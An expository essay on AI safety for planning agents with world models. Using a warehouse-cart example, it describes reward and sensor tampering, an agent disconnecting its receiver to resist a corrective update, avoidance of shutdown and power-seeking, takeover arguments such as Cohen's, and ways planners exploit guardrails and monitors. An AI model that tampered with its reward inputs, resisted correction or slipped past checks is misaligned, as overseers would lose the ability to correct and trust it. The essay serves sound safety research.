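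The drawback is that the mistakes happen in the real world. Suppose the predictor's estimated success rate of 0.9 is based on 20 recorded trips, 18 of them successful. The planner will change routes once the estimate falls below 0.79, where the wet route's value drops to 5.9. If the true success rate is 0.6, that takes about a dozen more trips, about five of which fail. If the estimate is based on 200 trips, it takes about 116 more, with about 46 failures. A warehouse operator could perhaps tolerate these failures, but the operators of a fusion reactor or a car could not.

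Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, ran the cycle on a real Franka arm. They trained a policy inside a video model to put a cup on a plate and to push a cube into a dustpan. In the first round, the policy for the cube learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, because the video model simulated that movement inaccurately. They recorded the new policy's attempts on the real arm, retrained the video model on them and trained the policy again.

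| Task (30 real trials each) | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push the cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The second round added four successes in 30 on each task, few enough that chance could explain them. The change in behaviour is stronger evidence of improvement, because the retrained policy stopped moving in front of the cube and pushed it properly. The first round also helped on both tasks despite the exploit, so a policy can benefit from a flawed model while exploiting its mistakes.

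Adding failures to the training data doesn't necessarily make a predictor better at telling plans that will succeed from plans that will fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies robot models that predict success too often. Adding new failures from the policy cut this overprediction by 12.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the scores of actions that succeed. A planner only compares scores, so if a predictor lowers every plan's score by the same amount, the planner will still choose the same plan.

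## When the predictions are right and the objective is wrong

The remedies for model exploitation all treat the predictor's errors as the problem. Suppose the warehouse cart's predictor no longer makes any. The reward function still needs some way to detect that the cart has arrived, and the designers use a camera. It normally points at the dock, and a program pays the 10 points when the cart appears in the middle of the picture. But the camera stands on a post beside the cart's starting place. If the cart bumps the post, the camera swings round and the cart appears in the middle of the picture straight away. With the original charge of 1 per step, the plans score

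$$\text{bump the post: } 10 - 1 = 9 \qquad \text{short, wet: } 7 \qquad \text{long, dry: } 5.9$$

so the planner bumps the post and the goods never leave the start. The predictor's forecast was correct throughout, including what the camera would show.

The penalty of 50 for failing to arrive doesn't help, because the same camera is used to detect arrival. The bump still scores 9, while the best real delivery drops to 5.4.

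A less accurate predictor would have prevented this. If it gave the bump only a 0.7 chance of turning the camera far enough, the bump would score 6 and the cart would drive to the dock. With the correct probability, the cart chooses the bump and stops making deliveries.

The failure is also hard to spot from the data, so someone has to go and look at the dock. The planner predicted 9 points and received 9, so the predicted and real rewards match. An ensemble of accurate predictors would all make the same prediction about the bump, so the uncertainty penalty would be zero, and retraining on new trips would leave that prediction unchanged.

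V-JEPA 2-AC has the same weakness in principle, because its objective is the distance to a goal photograph. Holding a print of that photograph in front of the camera would score very well. The planner is unlikely to find this plan, since it only compares small gripper movements.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this problem into a research programme at the Alignment Research Center. In their thought experiment, a vault protects a diamond with cameras, robot arms and trap doors. A predictor takes the video so far and a plan for the machinery, and predicts the future video. As *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* summarizes the set-up, a planner then looks for plans whose predicted video ends with a diamond still on the screen.

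Some plans for guarding a diamond stop a thief, while others let the thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos can be identical, and the plans may be too complicated for a person to follow, so a supervisor who watches the predicted video before approving a plan will approve either kind.

Better prediction makes this harder to notice. With a crude predictor, the planner can find only crude tricks, which may leave visible flaws. As the predictor improves, the planner can find ways to fool every sensor. Extra sensors help if fooling them takes more effort than doing the job. Suppose the warehouse adds more cameras, each on its own post, and bumping each post takes one step. Two cameras reduce the score for tampering to 8, three reduce it to 7, and with four the wet route scores higher. For the vault, nobody knows how many cameras would be enough.

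The predictor may well contain the missing fact, because it has to track where the camera points to predict what the camera will show after a bump. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a model to report the information it has about events off screen. The obvious method is to train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state, with training examples where people know the answer.

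*Core assumptions of ELK* describes two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator reports whether the diamond is in the vault, and a human simulator reports whether people would believe it is. They give the same answers unless a plan has fooled people, so the training data can't separate them. Christiano and colleagues try a series of richer training sets and find a counterexample to each. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

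### Would an advanced agent interfere with its reward?

In the cart example, the predictor was already accurate about the bump. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter (the author of AIXI) and Michael Osborne argue in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, that a sufficiently capable agent would discover such plans for itself. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, goes through their thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

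1. The agent has to learn from experience what produces its reward, and it is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations. It will consider that the reward is the number on the box, and also that the reward is whatever number the camera sees.
2. All its experience so far fits both explanations, and nothing in its design strongly favours the one its makers had in mind.
3. A test is cheap and worth making. The agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward goes to 1, because that is how the equipment works.
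4. The agent can act in so many ways that at least one of them would give it lasting control of what the camera sees.
5. People would try to stop it, and a sufficiently advanced agent would win that contest.

Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that humans would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed. The number on the card is already at its maximum, but the agent can always use more resources to make sure nobody takes the card away.

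The first three steps are plausible for any system that learns its reward from experience and explores widely. The last two require abilities that no warehouse cart has. The argument also depends on the agent choosing actions for the reward it expects, a point of dispute raised in the interview. The objection that an agent may not choose this way is serious for a trained policy. The CoinRun agents, for example, had learned to run to the end of the level whether or not doing so earned a reward. The objection is weak for a planner, which is programmed to rank plans by predicted reward.

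Cohen suggests several ways to avoid this problem, including agents that consider only near-term reward. That would rule out a long plan to secure the camera, but not a quick trick like the bump. If the cart's planner looks one step ahead, the bump scores 9 and each real route scores −1.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask which designs would give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward. An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing because it helps achieve something else. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event increases its observed reward. The agent might tamper with its reward function, for instance by rewriting the program that computes the reward, or with the function's input, as the cart does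 when it turns the camera.

Against rewriting, they develop an idea of Jürgen Schmidhuber's. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that time. At time $k$, a standard agent maximizes the first of these sums, and Schmidhuber's agent the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

A standard cart would gain by changing its program to give 1,000 points for standing still. The second sum scores that future using the current reward function, which gives no points for standing still.

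The cart can still have a reason to resist correction under today's function. Ignoring the camera, suppose the designers are about to send the update that adds the penalty of 50. The cart could use one step to disconnect its receiver. If the update arrives, the cart will take the dry route, which scores 5.9 under today's function. If the cart disconnects first, it will take the wet route and score $7 - 1 = 6$, which is 0.1 more.

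Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current reward function would keep determining all its actions. The cart then expects to take the wet route either way, so disconnecting would only lose it a point. In their small grid-world example, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who changes it to reward diamonds. A standard agent rewrites the function to reward both. An agent that plans with the current function but predicts that the new one will determine its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores the coming change collects diamonds, as intended. This last result assumes that the function scores only states of the world and that nothing else in the world reacts to the function.

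A model-predictive controller with a written reward formula works much like the agent that collects diamonds, because it plans as if its current formula will apply to the whole sequence of actions. Systems that learn to predict reward from experience, such as MuZero and Dreamer, are more exposed to reward tampering. If their data include a case where someone tampered with the reward program, they can learn to predict the high reward that followed.

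None of this stops the cart from bumping the post, because today's function still takes the camera's picture as its input. For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, here the predictor's internal state. If that state records both the cart's position and the camera's direction, a function that uses only the position gives no reward for the bump, which then scores −1. But the function has to interpret the internal state correctly, which is the diamond problem again. Retraining the predictor may also change how it encodes the same belief, so a function that worked before could then misinterpret it.

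Everitt and colleagues point out that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function in the first place.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, would help with almost any final goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents would tend to pursue them. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied in 2019 that such fears project human nature onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a version of Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that they could prove without assuming anything about a machine's nature.

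Suppose that at the end of its shift the cart can either let the staff switch it off for good or drive to one of three parking bays and stay there. Only the reward for the final outcome matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the best policy avoids being switched off. With 99 bays, being off is best in only 1 of every 100 assignments.

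The theorem generalizes this counting to any reward function by shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way and comparing how many versions favour each option. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, then under certain conditions at least as many versions favour the larger set. A switched-off agent has only one lasting outcome available, so for most versions the best policy avoids shutdown.

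Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R$ is the value of the state to an agent that acts optimally for the reward function $R$, and the average runs over a range of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front puts short and long horizons on one scale. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a cart that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A running cart that can move to any of three bays gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4.

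The result doesn't depend on a desire for power or anything resembling human nature, so it answers part of what LeCun and Zador wrote. But it counts reward functions as if each shuffled version were equally likely, and designers don't choose them that way. The cart's real reward function subtracts 1 point per step. If the cart loses no points while it is off, then being off is the best available outcome after a delivery, and the cart has no reason to avoid the switch. Before the delivery, the cart would lose the 7 points it expects if it were switched off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to write good reward functions, but suspect that it may be hard to write one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

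They also acknowledge other limits. The proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully, and learned policies are rarely optimal. Even in these environments, more power isn't always better. In one small environment they construct, the action leading to more power is optimal only a third of the time. The theorem also doesn't establish when an agent that gains power takes it from others.

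*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later relaxed the requirement of optimality, extending the result to procedures that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. These include any procedure that chooses based on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) limits its prediction about trained policies to those that actually optimize the reward they were trained on.

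A planner fits the extended theory better than a trained policy does, because anyone can redirect it by swapping the goal photograph. But it can seek power only through outcomes it compares. V-JEPA 2-AC compares only a few arm movements, so the outcomes it compares probably never include being switched off. With a longer horizon and a predictor that covers more of the world, a planner would compare such outcomes, even if the predictor still had no goals.

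### The dispute over LeCun's architecture

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 under the title *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It has a world model, a planner, and a cost module that scores predicted states. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the planner looks for the lowest total.) In a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, argued that this design would be safe. The planner chooses actions to minimize

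$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t}\sum_{j} G_j(s_t)$$

where $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the final predicted state $s_T$ is from the goal, and each $G_j$ is a guardrail, a fixed cost that applies to every predicted state along the way. V-JEPA 2-AC has the first term but not the second.

LeCun begins his case by contrasting planners with language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ pieces is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is 37% when $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, but a model that checks its work can recover. A planner evaluates a whole course of action before it acts, and LeCun considers it steerable because it must satisfy its objectives. The guardrails are immutable, so the system can't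 learn to bypass them. On the risk of machines taking over, LeCun holds that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, even in humans, and that these systems will be subservient because their designers write the objectives.

Steven Byrnes had published an objection that spring, titled *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that the architecture could lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody works out what to put in the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired part of the cost module that acts as the system's basic drives. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests drives such as hunger (a low battery), pain, curiosity, and pleasure at seeing people happy.

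Byrnes first considers the selfish drives. A capable system that minimizes hunger, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to take control of its own power supply. Removing the hunger, pain and curiosity drives wouldn't solve this, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell give the system similar reasons.

The kind drives then have to outweigh the selfish ones, and Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to write them. The paper gives no code, so Byrnes guesses that engineers would train a network on video frames that people have labeled for whether the humans in them are happy, in pain, or praising the robot, then freeze it inside the cost module. A room full of people strapped to beds on morphine drips, thanking the robot, might then get an almost perfect score. The planner would also search for anything else the network wrongly scores well, such as a film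 with odd textures that the robot plays to itself on a loop. The planner could exploit the critic's estimates of future cost in the same way.

The film is input tampering, which an immutable cost module doesn't prevent. Immutability stops the system from rewriting its costs, but the frozen network still computes them from whatever the sensors deliver. Immutability can also make it harder for designers to correct the cost. The 2022 paper rules out external modifications to the intrinsic cost, so a team that discovered a missing penalty couldn't simply add it there, although another module, the configurator, may adjust the cost to some extent.

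Guardrails work well when engineers can measure the quantity they care about and list the ways it can go wrong. The limits on fan speeds in Google's server hall meet both conditions. The warehouse's engineers could likewise add a penalty of 20 for moving the camera, which lowers the bump's score to −11. But if the cart can push a mirror in front of the lens in two steps, that plan scores 8, which is still higher than the score for a real delivery.

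In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, Roman Leventov proposes an "Altruism Controller", a module that tracks how much of each plan's score comes from concern for people and how much from power, resources and similar aims. When the mix looks unusual for the situation, the controller makes the system replan at a higher level or reconfigures the planner. For example, saving electricity would normally dominate the plan for a single arm movement, but people's happiness should dominate the plan for a day. Leventov also suggests training critics to evaluate whether plans reflect sound ethics, science and reasoning.

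Leventov granted that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter even the "immutable" cost. Byrnes replied in the comments that it would be unclear what code to write even if only one person's opinion of good reasoning counted. In response, Leventov further proposed training the system on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model.

The controller takes advantage of the planner's separate cost terms. A monitor can read how much each term contributed to the total, which is much harder with a trained policy. But the monitor would miss the cart's bump, because the bump's 10 points come from the same term that rewards a real delivery.

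In his talk, LeCun listed how to learn the cost modules and how to plan with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems. He and Byrnes therefore agree that the design is unfinished, but they disagree about the order of work. Byrnes wants researchers to halt the rest of the programme until they know how to make such a system care about people or stay under human control. LeCun expects to solve alignment by trial and error in sandboxes, and compares writing objectives to making laws, which people have long done for entities more powerful than any individual. He has also compared AI safety to turbojet safety, which engineers achieved by repeated refinement.

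Trial and error should work for the cart, since an empty dock is easy to notice and a camera is easy to move. It works less well for the vault, where the test would have to reveal that the diamond on the screen is a fake. The comparison with law also supports both sides. Legislators close loopholes after companies find them, but only because the companies can't stop them from changing the law.

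## What a goal-free predictor still contributes to safety

The cart that bumped its camera post had an accurate predictor but a badly measured reward. Defenders of goal-free predictors can argue that the predictor was still useful for safety, because its forecast showed that the camera would turn and the goods would stay put. Anyone who checked that forecast could have stopped the plan. They can also argue that such an agent has only one objective, which engineers can read and change, and that engineers can use the same predictor to estimate a plan's harm and block the plan. How much these benefits matter depends on the agent's design.

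### One objective instead of two

The penalty of 50 for failing to arrive made the planner switch the cart from the wet route, worth 2, to the dry one, worth 5.4. If the predictor had somehow acquired a preference for the wet route, it could reverse that choice with a small distortion. Putting the wet route's chance of arrival at 0.96 instead of 0.9 would raise its score to 5.6, and the planner would take it.

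A predictor without goals can also be wrong by 0.06, with the same result, but its error won't shift to cancel the designers' correction. If they raise the penalty to 100, its output stays at 0.96, the wet route's score drops to 3.6, and the dry route wins at 4.9. A predictor that favoured the wet route could raise its output to 0.98, and the wet route would win again at 5.8. Designers can therefore measure a goal-free predictor's error or leave a margin for it. The planner will still look for other errors to exploit, but the predictor won't be optimizing against the designers as well.

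This benefit applies only to the predictor, because a trained policy can hold a second objective in its own weights, as the CoinRun agents did. The benefit also requires that the predictor actually has no goals, and training it for accuracy isn't enough to prove that.

### Training a disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to rule out a hidden objective. Their design, Scientist AI, works on statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code instead of sensor readings. Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$, the predictor outputs $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true.

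Before training, a program makes every record in the data true by rewriting most text as a communication act, such as "the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward". Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs count as plain facts. The predictor then learns to explain why people wrote what they wrote. If a record contains somebody's claim that $x$, the explanation must include a probability that $x$ is true. A user can later ask about the world in the form used for plain facts and get an estimate of what is true, whereas a language model might produce what a person would say.

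The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a broad prior on a fixed set of data. No part of the training may reward, rank or select a predictor based on what happens after people use its answers, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes and choosing between saved versions by their error in use.

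A symmetry can make "goal-free" precise. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should make no difference to the predictor's training. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a number line at random, and each published forecast shifts the odds. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 needs a matching pull towards −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't exclude all steering.

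V-JEPA 2-AC comes fairly close to this condition, since its developers trained it once on recordings that other people had made. Dreamer's usual training loop does not, because the world model shapes the actor, whose behaviour supplies the next batch of data. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add observed consequences to the data for a later, separate training run. The paper's theorem doesn't apply to either system, because neither has the posterior over statements as its training target.

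### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a predictor behind a guardrail, a program that asks the predictor how much an answer would raise the chance of some harm $H$ that people have specified. The guardrail withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\alpha$ is a threshold. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.5% to 2% has a difference of 1.4, so a guardrail with $\alpha = 1$ withholds it.

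Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would still raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They prove that at every step $t$ of training

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor at step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The predictors that random initialization could produce can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

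The proof takes a few lines. Its conclusion depends on the two numbers being small, and nobody can calculate either for a real system.

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming each of 100 users would take 100 bad replies. To harm them all, the predictor must wrongly pass all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, then $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$, of them make every error. The recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same argument using the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins with a probability of $10^{-200}$.

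An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. Suppose a predictor's errors form an arrow that points in a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, 10 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the arrow's squared length lies in those 10 dimensions. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 10% lies there, the appendix's formula puts the probability of a dangerous predictor below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$.

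The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training receives no signal about which predictors are dangerous, but it does penalize each false "safe" because that answer departs from the posterior. Each coordinated lie therefore increases a deceptive predictor's training loss, and the outcome of the lies does nothing to reduce it.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A network that underrates slow psychological harm would misjudge all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 0.001, and the theorem would still hold but guarantee little. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes. They propose a test in which red-teamers search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. The test could refute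 a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't establish that claim.

The paper also has a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. The posterior's safety behind that guardrail is a further assumption, because small risks can add up. If fifty answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.2$ passes them all, and together they raise a 0.5% chance of harm to 43%.

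LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument doesn't cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents that contain the predictor. A forecast that causes the warehouse cart to run over someone's foot would be a one-off mistake. On larger agents, the abstract says the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

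### From predictor to agent

LawZero intends to build such agents itself. Its paper *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), divides agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. LawZero plans to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. In the warehouse, the predictor supplies much of the intelligence, and the designers add goal-directedness by attaching a planner and affordances by attaching wheels.

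In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio describes two stages of using the predictor. Companies would first use it as a guardrail around their existing agents. Later, developers would use it to estimate the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, and turn these estimates into a policy. Bengio compares this with model-based reinforcement learning, and it is close to how a planner uses a world model.

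The host, Rob Wiblin, raised the old objection that such a question-answering system is too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio replied that the danger comes from training the agent and its guardrail separately, because a clever policy could then find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, especially if the policy learned from past refusals. He would train one network to do both jobs and restrict the policy wherever the harm estimate is unreliable, much as an uncertainty penalty restricts a planner. He says the same mathematics extends to this agent, but the published paper leaves the safety of agents to future work. The guarantees also require training from scratch, so a company that fine-tuned an existing language model would not get them.

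*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on LessWrong, welcomes the guardrail but calls the larger plan "not doable". It argues that enough intelligence can trivially bring affordances and goal-directedness. This is hard to dispute for the whole system, since a short program that ranks a predictor's forecasts is already a planner. The argument is weaker for the predictor alone, because somebody still has to write and run that program. However, a company that wants an agent will do so, as LawZero's plan assumes.

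### Reading and replacing the objective

Anyone with access to an agent of this kind, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, can read its goal and replace it without retraining the predictor. This makes the agent easier for engineers to correct, but also easier to misuse. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal.

Reading the objective also doesn't tell an engineer what behavior it will produce. "10 points when the cart appears in the middle of the picture" looks harmless. With a goal-free predictor, engineers can test the objective by running the planner on it with the wheels disconnected and looking at the plan it selects. The plan here would be "bump the post", and they could fix the reward before the cart moved. With a Dreamer actor, they would have to train a new policy first.

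### Plans that people can inspect

How much does a plan reveal about what an agent will do? Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get stuck for good. They trained four kinds of agent on 25 million moves each:

- MuZero, which plans by tree search.
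- Thinker, which learns for itself how to use a world model for planning.
- DRC, a recurrent network that has no world model but improves when it gets more time to compute.
- IMPALA, a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

They then trained a separate network to forecast each agent's next five moves, counting a forecast as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current position and move, the network's forecasts for MuZero were correct 40% of the time. Adding the rollout that MuZero's search had visited most raised this to 87%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the inner activations of DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate improvement.

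The network also had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square, which had no effect on the reward, within five moves. Plans helped with this too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't, probably because those agents had learned to ignore the square. A supervisor often needs to know about things that don't affect the reward, like the worker's foot that the cart's reward function left out.

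Chung and colleagues modified MuZero so that its world model also learned to reproduce the full picture of the puzzle, which is why its plans contained the blue square. The original MuZero's plan would be mostly a list of moves with predicted rewards.

The researchers also ran DRC and IMPALA inside a separate world model that the agents never used. With an accurate model, these simulations predicted the agents' behaviour even better than MuZero's plans predicted MuZero's. A goal-free predictor can therefore help people anticipate an agent that doesn't plan with it, but the predictor has to be good. When the researchers shrank the model, cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves at random, or blurred its position, action forecasts from simulation generally worsened more than those from plans. For forecasts about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust.

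The study covers one puzzle and four algorithms, and a trained network, not a person, read the plans. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used simple probes to find plans in DRC's activations after all, and changed the agent's behaviour by editing those plans. So an agent without an explicit planner may still plan, but people need research tools to read its plans, whereas an explicit planner can print its plan.

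### Limits inside the search

A planner can also use predictions of harm directly. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but other terms can outweigh it. Suppose the warehouse has a rush order and raises the charge per step from 1 to 5. With the penalty still at 50, the wet route scores −6 and the dry one −10.6, so the cart goes back through the water. A rule that excludes any route with a failure rate above 5% would keep the cart on the dry floor however high the step charge.

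Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) built such a rule into Dreamer in *SafeDreamer*. Their world model predicts a cost as well as a reward, and the agent seeks the most reward among plans whose predicted cost stays below a limit. One version plans at run time with a modified cross-entropy method. In each round, if enough candidate action sequences stay below the cost limit, the planner keeps those with the highest predicted reward from that group. If too few do, it ignores reward and keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

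Other versions adjust the weight on safety violations automatically, raising it whenever violations exceed the limit. On Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without touching hazards, SafeDreamer reduced violations to nearly zero, even when the robot had only camera images. It learned to recognize violations by committing some during training, which is acceptable in a simulator.

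A safety filter leaves the planner or policy alone and checks each action on its way to the motors. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one on a learned world model. A classifier gives each internal state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the state is a failure. The filter then learns the worst margin that lies ahead if the robot does its best to stay safe:

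$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(f(z,a))\big\}$$

where $f$ is the world model. Suppose the cart stands 1.5 metres from the edge of a loading bay and has no brakes. A push that gives it 2 metres per second makes it roll 2 metres, so the state just after the push has a margin of 1.5 but a $V$ of −0.5. The cart is still on the floor, but nothing can stop it from going over. A push at 1.5 metres per second rolls it 1.125 metres and leaves a $V$ of 0.375. The filter passes the gentler push and replaces the harder one with the safest action it can find.

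On a real Franka arm, the filter kept the robot from spilling the contents of a bag, a failure that is hard to define with a formula. It worked with both a learned policy and a human operator. Like any learned model, the filter can give wrong outputs with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) therefore added the world model's uncertainty in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, so that the filter also steers away from states where the model's predictions are too uncertain.

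### Why a checker needs more than average accuracy

A checker that is right 99% of the time can still be of little use. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the checker will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 plans, and the staff may stop paying attention to them.

Optimization makes a safety checker more likely to let a harmful plan through. Suppose the checker wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, its errors are independent, and harmful plans have higher predicted reward than safe ones. If the planner finishes its search and then submits only the plan with the highest predicted reward, that harmful plan passes 0.1% of the time. If the planner instead checks every candidate during the search and considers 1,000 harmful ones, at least one passes 63% of the time, and the planner will choose a harmful plan. Methods like SafeDreamer's check candidates during the search.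 This lets them find a safe alternative where a final veto would only stop the robot, but it also gives harmful plans far more chances to pass.

Sharing a predictor adds to the problem because the planner and the checker can then make the same mistake. If the cart's predictor wrongly puts the wet route's failure rate at 1%, the planner overrates the route and a checker that uses the same forecast approves it. A separately trained checker might not make that mistake. The risk of shared mistakes is a drawback of Bengio's single network, although a single network lets developers train the policy to avoid cases where the harm estimate is weak.

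In the 2025 talk, Bengio argues that the predictor may fail to report something it could have worked out, but with enough data and computation its confident answers should be right, so a guardrail can refuse whenever the predictor is unsure. If the estimated chance of injury is 1% but the plausible range runs up to 15%, a guardrail with a limit of 5% would block the plan. The supporting result in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is that confident mistakes become rare among the questions people normally ask. An optimizer's queries fall outside that normal range, and it will find a rare mistake if exploiting it improves its score. The paper leaves adversarial questions out of scope, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial case "is hopeless".

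Checkers for software agents face the same difficulty. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) found that attackers can induce mistakes in text world models used as checkers.

Designers can reduce the pressure on the harm check by limiting how many plans the planner can submit to it. A warehouse could run the check only on the finished plan, keep the result out of the training data, and have the cart stop and call a person if the plan fails. The cart would lose some time, but the planner couldn't keep proposing variations until one passed.

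## Which reasons for optimism about language models carry over

Engineers have to add a harm check to a planner, but optimists about language models think the way developers train those models already provides much of this protection. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the best-known case for this in their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

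Their premises, together with one that other optimists often add, depend on three separate facts about a chat model:

- It learned from human writing.
- Most of its training rewarded accurate prediction, whatever happened as a result.
- Its developers can read and adjust every weight.

Belrose and Pope's argument about values depends on the model being trained on human writing. They argue that almost everyone in a society shares its values and children pick them up within a few years, so those values can't be very complicated. They also think a network that learns morality early will want to help people keep it moral as it gets more powerful. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope adds that training on human text makes networks more like people. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies that a smart network will certainly learn what people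 want, but that knowing this doesn't make it care.

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes the added premise, which is about prediction, as the usual argument that language models "don't really have goals", and replies that developers are giving them goals.

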